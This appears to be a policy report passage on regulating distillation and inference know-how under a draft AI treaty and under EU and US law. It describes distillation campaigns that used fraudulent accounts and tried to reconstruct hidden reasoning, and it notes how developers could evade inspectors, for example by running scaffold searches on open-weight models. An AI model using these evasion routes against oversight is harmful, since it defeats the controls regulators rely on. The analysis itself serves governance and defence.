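- **Teacher's compute:** the student's total includes the compute that went into training the teacher.
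- **Generation compute:** the student's total includes only the compute the teacher used to write the data.

### The same student under each rule

The table uses the student from the earlier distillation example, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights whose fine-tuning on 800,000 answers takes about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. It assumes that the teacher took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about as much as DeepSeek-V3, and uses 37 billion weights per token. It applies the MIRI draft's post-training limits, which require approval above 10^22 FLOP and forbid runs above 10^23 FLOP.

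| Rule | FLOP counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Irrelevant | Forbidden |
| Disclosure | 1.5 × 10^21 | Allowed without approval, if the developer names the teacher |
| Teacher's compute | About 3 × 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Generation compute, all answers kept | 1.8 × 10^21 | Allowed without approval |
| Generation compute, 1 answer in 100 kept | 3.1 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| Generation compute, 1 answer in 1,000 kept | 3 × 10^23 | Forbidden |

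Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, as Aguirre proposes, would effectively ban training on the outputs of any teacher above the limit. The amount added would also be the same however much the student learned, so the thousand answers that trained s1 would count as much as a billion answers. Drafters could divide the teacher's compute among everyone who uses it, but then almost none of it would count toward any one student's total. If the teacher generates a trillion tokens a day for a year, the student's 4 billion tokens are about 1/90,000 of its output, and the same fraction of its training compute is about 3 × 10^19 FLOP.

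Counting generation compute makes the rule stricter for hard problems than for easy ones, because the teacher writes many failed answers to a hard problem for each good one. This suits a treaty aimed at successors that surpass their teachers. The rule does little to restrict small, well-chosen datasets. This teacher would use about 4 × 10^17 FLOP to write a thousand answers of 5,000 tokens each. Even if the developer threw away 999 answers for each one it kept, the total would stay far below 10^22 FLOP.

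The two counting rules depend on disclosure, though disclosure itself does not limit training. A developer who buys answers from a closed model usually does not know the model's size, so cannot calculate the compute behind them. A permit could require the model's owner to give each buyer a certified figure for that compute.

### What European law counts

The European Commission adopted a version of the generation rule in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines explain how developers should add up a model's compute to see whether it passes the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If a developer trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the total includes the compute used to generate that data, including any samples the developer discards. In the guidelines' example, a developer who generates 100 samples and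 trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100.

The European guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher but count the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds into the new model. If the student's base model took 10^24 FLOP to train and the developer kept one in 100 of the teacher's answers, the total is about 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it from the base model.

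Publicly accessible synthetic data is also exempt, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. On a plain reading, a company could generate a large dataset, publish it, and exclude the compute used to generate it from its own total. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines are the Commission's interpretation and do not bind the courts.

The Commission's outside experts had recommended that it count less computation. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose counting computation if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

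Written answers fail both tests, since a developer can store them and use them to train any number of models. The experts compare generating them to preparing an ordinary dataset. They also doubt that anyone could reliably count the computation involved. For example, the answers in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers, came from 17 models, many of them closed models with undisclosed compute. The experts would, however, count a teacher model's computation when the teacher supplies token probabilities during training.

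This distinction produces odd results for the example student. If the teacher graded 8 billion tokens during on-policy distillation, this would add about 6 × 10^20 FLOP to the total. If the teacher instead wrote 400 billion tokens of answers in advance, of which the developer kept one in 100, it would use 50 times as much compute, but none of that compute would count toward the total.

In the experts' own example, AlphaGo Zero, a rule that counted only updates to the weights would miss most of the compute. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so the search used over 500 times as much. The experts would count the search, because the games depended on the network's current state. But a language model developer could generate many answers, train on them later, and argue that generating them should not count because the data was reusable. For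 a training cap, the Commission's approach is safer. It also fits the AI Act better, since the preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge.

### Disclosure in Europe

According to the European Commission, European law also requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. Most providers must also tell businesses that build on the model what type of data they used and where it came from, and must keep fuller records for the authorities. Developers of free, open-source models may be exempt from these last two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

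These duties would probably not apply to the example student. Its fine-tuning uses about 0.15% of the 10^24 FLOP used to train its base model, far below the one-third share at which a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties. A disclosure rule for distillation would need a different trigger, such as any deliberate training run that uses another model's outputs.

### New York and California

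New York briefly had a law that explicitly mentioned distillation. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, applied to "frontier models" that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. According to a client alert on JD Supra, a legal news site, it also applied to models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. The definition of distillation covered training on a larger model's outputs as well as other uses of the larger model.

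The legislature removed this part before the law took effect. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, now defines a frontier model only by training compute above 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but the definition does not mention distillation or the compute used to generate training data.

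Cooley reports that New York took this definition almost word for word from SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which has applied since January 2026. So neither state has a special rule for distilled models.

The original New York rule would not have covered the example student either. Its threshold was $5 million, which buys about 5 × 10^24 FLOP at the MIRI team's estimate of about a million dollars per 10^24 FLOP. The student's fine-tuning would cost around $1,500. A cost threshold can identify a large company making a smaller version of its leading model, but not a small team copying part of a model's skill.

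### What inspectors would see under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft gives inspectors a good view of training runs above 10^22 FLOP, since they see the code and data before they approve a run. They can refuse a run if their access is inadequate, and the treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training. That body also maintains the list of approved techniques.

Scher and colleagues do not say whether distillation would be on that list. If it were left off, inspectors could easily recognise on-policy distillation, because the code has to run the teacher or request its probabilities while the student trains. Training on a model's written answers is harder to exclude, because the same code can train on answers written by people. A list of techniques cannot allow one and exclude the other without a rule about data.

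Inspectors could look for such answers in the data itself, but Erben and colleagues warn that it is difficult to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text and which model produced it. Inspectors would therefore need purchase records, logs from the teacher's owner or a signed statement from the developer to compare with the data. If the statement were false, the technical body would at least have clear grounds for stopping the run.

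None of this applies below 10^22 FLOP, so the developer of the example student model would not have to show anyone the code or the data. A lower threshold for runs that use model outputs would be hard to enforce. If it were 10^20 FLOP, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could finish a run of that size in under two hours, and the s1 run would still fall below the threshold.

A permit can do more by regulating the teacher's owner. It could require the owner to report customers who buy outputs for training, refuse those without authorisation, and record how much text each one receives. Inspectors can identify the company selling the outputs even when they cannot find the student's developer. These conditions do not help with open-weight teachers, which anyone can run privately.

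### The accusations of 2026

The terms of service for closed models already prohibit some training on the models' outputs. Disputes in 2026 tested how well these bans work. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Skills targeted |
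|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis, operating computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming as an agent, tool use |

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence from technical records, in some cases with supporting evidence from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

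A ban on "training on a model's outputs" should state that outputs include grades. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. A model trained this way learns from Claude's scores without training on text Claude wrote.

Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that OpenAI and Google have reported or detected similar efforts. In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory accusing Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's statement. The agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They described distillation as the core of the companies'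 development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the allegations on 9 September. A spokesperson called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

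It is unclear from the numbers how much the accused companies gained. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges by Anthropic's count, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. That is a reason to doubt that distillation explains most of its progress. But the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are 150 times the size of the dataset used to train s1 to reason at length. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the disputed data, which only the accused companies could do.

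### Government action

The US government has so far mostly issued warnings and prepared to act. Sokhansanj reports that in April the White House issued a memorandum about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", and a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. A month later, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill and the government to impose sanctions.

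In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the chip curbs and the distillation crackdown together threatened Chinese developers' progress. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing abroad. That forecast is about chips, so it does not show how much Moonshot depends on American models' outputs.

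### Technical defences

Companies can also try to make their models harder to distil. Four kinds of defence are under discussion, but there is little public evidence that any of them works.

**Account checks** are meant to establish who is using a model and whether many accounts are working together. Anthropic has tightened verification for the types of account that distillers most often misused, and it shares warning signs with other companies. It detected the MiniMax campaign while it was under way, but it attributes more than 13 million exchanges to that campaign, which shows the limits of detection. When a provider blocks an account, a new one often replaces it.

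**Hidden reasoning** gives a buyer the answer without the reasoning steps. This should make distillation harder, since s1 and DeepSeek's student models were trained on long written reasoning. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to obtain or reconstruct Claude's reasoning anyway. Sokhansanj, writing five months later, sees no evidence that distillers have obtained full private reasoning. According to Zhou, Anthropic added further protections in October, including limits on editing a conversation's history. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to check an answer.

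**Watermarks** are statistical patterns that a provider adds to a model's choice of words and can later detect with a secret key. They could help an inspector trace where a dataset came from, though they do not prevent training on it. Rewriting or translating the text weakens the pattern, and short answers contain too few words to carry a clear one. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that an owner would often fail to recognise a student model by a hidden trait it picked up from its teacher, because traits seldom passed between models from different families.

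**Altered outputs** are meant to be less useful for training but still useful to readers. Anthropic says it is developing such safeguards but gives no results. Planting a few mistakes would probably not be enough, since s1 improved greatly even though nearly half of its training answers were wrong. Changes large enough to spoil the training data could also mislead paying customers, who may include hospitals and engineers.

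These defences make distillation harder and give a regulator evidence, but a treaty could not rely on them to stop it. They also do not stop an owner from training a successor on its own model's outputs.

### Legal objections to treating distillation as theft

American companies and politicians often call unauthorised distillation theft. Sokhansanj argues that existing US law mostly does not support this:

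- **Copyright** does not protect a model's outputs unless a person contributed enough of the authorship, and distillation does not copy the model's software.
- **Patents** do not fit because distillation by itself does not copy a patented method, and the leading companies have not claimed that it does.
- **Trade secrets** require secrecy, but anyone with an account can obtain ordinary outputs. The argument would be stronger if a distiller obtained private reasoning or token probabilities.
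- **Computer fraud law** does not generally punish a breach of a website's terms. It may apply to someone who uses false credentials to regain access after a company has cut it off.

Sokhansanj builds on the last point by proposing to punish fraudulent access and let companies share information about it without breaking competition law. Sokhansanj would also have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation study whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities before Congress adopts stronger measures.

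Most of these objections would not apply to a treaty, because lawmakers can restrict a dangerous activity without deciding that anybody owns the result. But the objections do apply to a permit that simply enforces companies' terms of service. Such a permit would give each company a say over who may learn from its model, and the company would use it against competitors, whether or not they were dangerous.

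### Researchers and smaller firms

Distillation is also common practice. Anthropic calls it legitimate and says leading companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has called legitimate distillation a vital part of creating small, open models.

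Sokhansanj's broader objection is that it would be unfair to stop others from training on the leading companies' model outputs, because those companies trained their own models on other people's writing, open-source software and published research. Such a rule would also concentrate the technology further.

A training cap would make this concern more serious, because smaller firms could no longer catch up by training larger models. A permit that barred only outsiders from training on the outputs would make it worse still, because the permit holder could keep training its own successors on them while its competitors could not. Such a permit would exempt the companies that a treaty against superintelligence most needs to restrict, since those with the strongest models are most able to produce a dangerous successor. Any restriction therefore has to bind the permit holder as well as its customers.

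Researchers need a different exception, because nearly everything known about distillation, including the risk of inheriting hidden traits, comes from experiments that trained student models on a teacher's outputs. The MIRI draft lets its technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations and other safe activities, which could cover such experiments. Regulators could also approve smaller firms' student models for narrow tasks, such as sorting invoices, if tests show no gain in dangerous skills.

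### Model-written text on the public web

People have published large amounts of model-written text in articles, forum posts and code, usually without saying which model wrote it. A developer who collects text from the web will therefore train on other models' outputs without intending to. If a developer gathers 5 trillion tokens and 1% of them came from models, that is 50 billion tokens, over 12 times as many as in the example student's dataset.

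A ban, read literally, would make this training run unlawful. A rule that counted every teacher's training compute toward the new model's total would be almost as severe, because a few paragraphs written by a model above the cap would put the new model above it too. The developer could avoid the problem by using only text from before such models were common, but the new model would then lack information about later events.

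A workable rule would have to depend on what the developer knew and did. It could cover outputs that a developer requested from a model, bought, or took from a collection made for training, and exempt text collected only through a broad search of the web. It should continue to cover a collection after its owner publishes it, to close the gap in the European guidelines. Many public datasets name the models that wrote them, so a developer who used one could not easily claim ignorance. Somebody could still publish a teacher model's answers without naming the model, and a student model trained on them would be lawful unless an investigator could prove that the developer knew their source.

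## Why published prompting and scaffolding know-how is hard to license

Rules about training data apply to a training run, and a large run needs chips that inspectors can watch. A better prompt or scaffold needs no training run. To stop it from spreading, a treaty would have to license the know-how, requiring permission to publish or teach any method for getting more from a capped model. Critics can raise several objections, some stronger than others: the know-how is already public, copying it is free, it needs no special hardware, nobody can tell it apart from ordinary writing and programming, and many people find it independently.

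### Testing the argument from publication

Much of the know-how is public, and no treaty could recall the published papers on step-by-step prompting, GEPA and power sampling. A licence could still apply to methods not yet published, which may matter more over an agreement lasting decades.

Prompts and scaffolds take almost no effort to copy, even compared with weights. A model with 671 billion weights, at 16 bits each, is about 1.3 terabytes and would take about 30 hours to download over a 100-megabit home connection. The file that exposed the code of Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code in 2026 would take about five seconds. People can pass on a prompt such as "Let's think step by step" by word of mouth. A company might notice someone taking its weights, but it has little chance of noticing someone taking a prompt.

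Chips are easier to control than prompting or scaffolding know-how. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to be able to track new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them.

| | AI chips | Closed weights | Published prompts and scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make them | A few companies | Developers with many chips | Anyone who can write or program |
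| Cost of one more copy | About $30,000 for an H100 | Hours of downloading, for someone with access | Seconds of downloading, or nothing |
| What an inspector can check | Sales records, serial numbers, power use | Who has access to the servers | Very little |
| After they spread | A state can seize them | Nobody can recall them | Nobody can recall them |

A developer can write a scaffold on a laptop but needs access to a model to test it, and an automated search for better scaffolds may run the same tasks hundreds of times. If the model is hosted, its owner could notice that pattern. The developer could avoid detection by running the search on an open-weight model and then using the resulting scaffold with another model, since a scaffold developed on one model often helps others.

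The know-how is hard to define without including ordinary work, because a prompt is a piece of writing and a scaffold is a program that calls another program. If a regulator instead required a licence for any text that raises a model's score by some amount, an author could not know before publishing whether the text needed one, because the effect depends on the model and on the rest of the prompt. The step-by-step phrase, for example, helped far less in a prompt that already contained worked examples. Large, specialised software, such as a toolkit that directs a model to break into networks, is easier to recognise.

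Independent discovery is common for general ideas. DeepMind, Thomas Anthony and colleagues, and Paul Christiano all separately came up with the loop of amplifying a model and retraining it. In Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol built itself a scaffold about as good as the one OpenAI's engineers had made. Independent discovery is probably less common for the details that make one scaffold much better than another on a particular task.

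### Step-by-step prompting from 2022 to 2024

In January 2022, researchers at Google reported that large models got better at maths when the prompt included worked examples with the reasoning written out. That May, Kojima and colleagues showed that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt gave much of the benefit without any examples. By November, another team's automated search had found a better phrase. A 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues treated the method as one established technique among many. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length without being prompted to.

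A licensing office would have had to recognise the idea's importance before January 2022, when few people outside a handful of laboratories had reason to think about it. By May 2022, a useful version was short enough to memorise. The method became easy to regulate again only when OpenAI built it into a model's weights, because that took a training run at a single company.

### The Claude Code leak

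Companies try to keep some scaffolds private but do not always succeed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the full source code of Claude Code on npm, a public library of software packages. Anthropic had included a source map, a debugging file that lets a reader turn scrambled code back into the original. Readers could use the file to reconstruct roughly 512,000 lines (TechSpot, 2026), including the agent's architecture, its connections to tools and the logic that carries out its actions (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

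Anthropic promptly withdrew the package, but by then programmers had copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The company called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026) reports that a similar file had exposed the code in 2025. The 2026 leak came days after Anthropic accidentally revealed its forthcoming Mythos model (Nolan, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, 2026), but neither incident released a model's weights.

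Claude Code was unusually exposed because it runs on customers' computers. Anthropic was already sending every user a scrambled copy, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. A company that ran its scaffold on its own servers could guard it about as well as its weights.

The leak may have spread less capability than the 40,000 copies suggest. The code does nothing without a model, and METR found that Claude Code did no better than a simple loop on METR's tasks. The code would be more useful on tasks like those in CORE-Bench, where Claude Code did far better than an older scaffold.

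### Two readings of the MIRI research ban

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the treaty harder to verify. A research division of the treaty's technical body classifies this work as either controlled or banned. Researchers may do controlled research if the division can monitor it. Nobody may do banned research, and governments must not let anyone fund, teach or publish it.

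The article and its notes suggest different answers on whether prompting and scaffolds are covered. The article lists better methods for training general-purpose systems, training methods that escape monitoring, and advances in chips. It doesn't mention prompting, and the definition in Article II leaves prompting out of the "methods used to create frontier models". That exclusion does little to resolve the question, because the operative articles do not seem to use the defined term. The notes go further and say a ban would need to cover advances in the algorithms used in "pre-training, post-training, and inference". The division could adopt the broader view, since the article's list is open-ended and the technical body can change the categories.

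| Work | If the ban covers training methods only | If it also covers inference |
|---|---|---|
| A more efficient form of reinforcement learning | Restricted | Restricted |
| A sampling method such as Karan and Du's | Free | Restricted if the gain is large |
| A general-purpose agent scaffold, or a program that searches for one | Free | Probably restricted if the gain is large |
| A new all-purpose prompt | Free | Unclear, since the notes mention algorithms and not wording |
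| A scaffold for reading hospital scans | Free | Free, as research on a specific application |

The narrow reading doesn't address the risk, which Scher and colleagues themselves stress, that someone suddenly discovers how to make much better use of inference. Under the broad reading, a programmer who posts a better loop for coding agents, or a lecturer who teaches it, might be sharing banned research.

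The broad reading would also be much harder to enforce. The authors think a research ban is verifiable because the leading AI companies have only around 5,000 technical staff building frontier models, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A government agency could keep in touch with that many people. But many professional software developers could write a scaffold, and the authors cite an estimate of 47 million such developers, which is too many for an agency to keep in touch with.

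Classing general inference methods as controlled instead of banned would avoid the worst of this. Their authors would have to report them, so the technical body would learn early which old models to retest. Many hobbyists would never report theirs, but the large companies and universities probably would.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. Under its "born secret" doctrine, information about the design of atomic weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a classified document. It stays secret unless the government declassifies it.

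The doctrine came before a court in 1979, after *The Progressive*, a small monthly magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland. Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, had pieced together the main features of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public sources. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, records that on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from disclosing any restricted data in the article. Later that month he issued a longer-lasting injunction, finding that publication could cause grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm, a standard taken from the Supreme Court's Pentagon Papers case of 1971.

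The injunction lasted about six months. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, had worked out a cruder design, and in September a Wisconsin newspaper printed his letter describing it. The government dropped its case as moot. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine ran Morland's article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the injunction, or the doctrine behind it, was constitutional. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent for decisions about classified information.

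Government scientists complained that official statements in the lawsuit had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was largely right. A licensing office that refused permission to publish a prompt would likewise confirm that the prompt works.

Few prompting methods would meet Warren's standard, since he was weighing the risk of thermonuclear war. A scaffold that let a downloaded model attack power grids might come closer. It would be worse than Morland's article in one respect, because people could run it the same day they downloaded it, whereas Morland's readers still needed plutonium and a factory.

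### Bernstein and the encryption rules

A dispute over encryption is a closer parallel because it concerned computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method and described it in a mathematical paper, a program, and instructions in plain English. The State Department classed the method as a munition and told him he needed a licence to export any of the three. He sued in 1995. In 1996 a federal judge held for the first time that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

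The Commerce Department then took over and issued new rules, which exempted printed code but covered the same code on a floppy disk. In May 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one that those rules were unconstitutional because they required a licence before publication, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. For example, there was no deadline for a decision once officials had referred an application to the president. The majority wrote that the government could "restrain speech indefinitely with no clear criteria for review", as quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

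The court then agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion in Bernstein's favor. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules on open-source encryption, and the court dismissed the case in 2000. Bernstein tried again and lost in 2003, when the judge ruled that he lacked standing. The 1999 opinion is therefore not binding, though it suggests how another court might reason.

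A prompt resembles Bernstein's English instructions, and a scaffold resembles his program. The 1999 opinion did not rule out every licence for code, so a scheme with narrow criteria, a short deadline and a right of appeal would have a better chance of being upheld. But narrow criteria are hard to write when a prompt's effect varies so much from model to model. The judges stressed that Bernstein had written his code for people to read, so a scaffold that one model writes for another might get less protection.

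### Published information in US export law

US export rules generally do not apply to published information or software, meaning material available to the public without limits on passing it on. The government could put private scaffolds on its control list and require a licence to send one abroad or to show one to a foreign colleague in the United States (a "deemed export"). Once the author posts the code online, the exemption for published material would normally apply. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's hosted models within days, but the same law does little to restrict a method in a public paper.

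The exemption also lets a company avoid the licence simply by publishing. The government could close this gap with a special rule, as it did for encryption in the 1990s, but somebody would probably challenge it, as Bernstein challenged the encryption rule.

Leaked code is a harder case. During the *Progressive* dispute, a researcher found a detailed weapons report in a public library because officials had declassified it by mistake. Warren ruled that the mistake did not put the report in the public domain. A court might rule the same way on Claude Code's leaked code, but the copies would still exist.

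These obstacles come from US law, and other states could adopt stricter rules. But the MIRI draft depends on the United States as one of its two leading members, and a treaty cannot authorise the US government to do what the First Amendment forbids.

### Secret scaffolds and unwritten skill

The best scaffolds may not be public. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the leading Terminal-Bench 2 score with Claude Opus 4.6 from the scaffold's public code. Its makers may have withheld part of the scaffold, or the result may have depended on undocumented settings. When a company keeps a valuable scaffold on its own servers, a regulator can treat it much like closed weights, by demanding access for tests and limiting who may receive a copy.

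Some skill is tacit, meaning that people can't write all of it down. An experienced engineer reads the log of a failed run and knows which of 20 possible changes to try. SkillsBench suggests that such experience matters, since models did better with instruction files prepared by people than with their own untested ones.

States have sometimes controlled tacit knowledge by employing the people who have it. After the Second World War, the United States recruited German rocket engineers. Scher and colleagues also cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Such programmes suit a small group of specialists, but far more people are good at writing scaffolds, and many of them learned the skill at ordinary software jobs.

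Automation is also making this skill less scarce. Models can already improve scaffolds and instruction files cheaply when a program tests their drafts. Unwritten skill may slow the spread of the best methods for now, but negotiators should not count on it in a treaty meant to last decades.

### Slowing publication

A treaty could slow the spread of know-how without trying to stop it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with research publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, which led biologists to adopt voluntary guidelines prohibiting some especially dangerous recombinant DNA experiments. Those biologists depended on laboratories and grants, which made a shared norm easier to uphold. A hobbyist who writes scaffolds needs neither, but a norm could still influence universities, conferences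 and large companies.

Even a modest slowdown could make re-testing less frequent. In the earlier example of a permit based on hacking ability, the permit could last twice as long if slower publication cut the model's yearly improvement from fourfold to twofold.

But regulators learn from the same papers as everyone else. If companies and attackers kept improving their scaffolds in private, the official tests would miss more of what models can do, and the regulator would need a wider safety margin. In the same example, doubling the margin from 1.5 to 3 would rule out any permit, since 14 hours × 3 is 42 hours, above the danger level of 40. Researchers could reduce this problem by sending important methods to the regulator a few weeks before publishing them, much as security researchers often report software vulnerabilities privately before disclosing them.

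### Licensing use instead of knowledge

A treaty can also leave know-how unrestricted and control what people run. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly works this way. It restricts who may make, transfer and use listed chemicals, but does not stop the sale of chemistry textbooks. Under a similar rule for capped models, anyone could publish a scaffold, but an operator could not offer a hosted model with internet access or a very large token budget until the combination had passed a test.

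This approach avoids most of the difficulties of licensing know-how. The duty falls on a few companies that inspectors can find, and it applies no matter how many people invented the scaffold or where they published it. A court would probably see it as regulating conduct rather than speech, though a ban on letting a model answer certain questions could still raise free-speech objections.

The approach does not work for open-weight models run on private chips, but licensing know-how would not work there either, because anyone who can download the weights can also download a scaffold.
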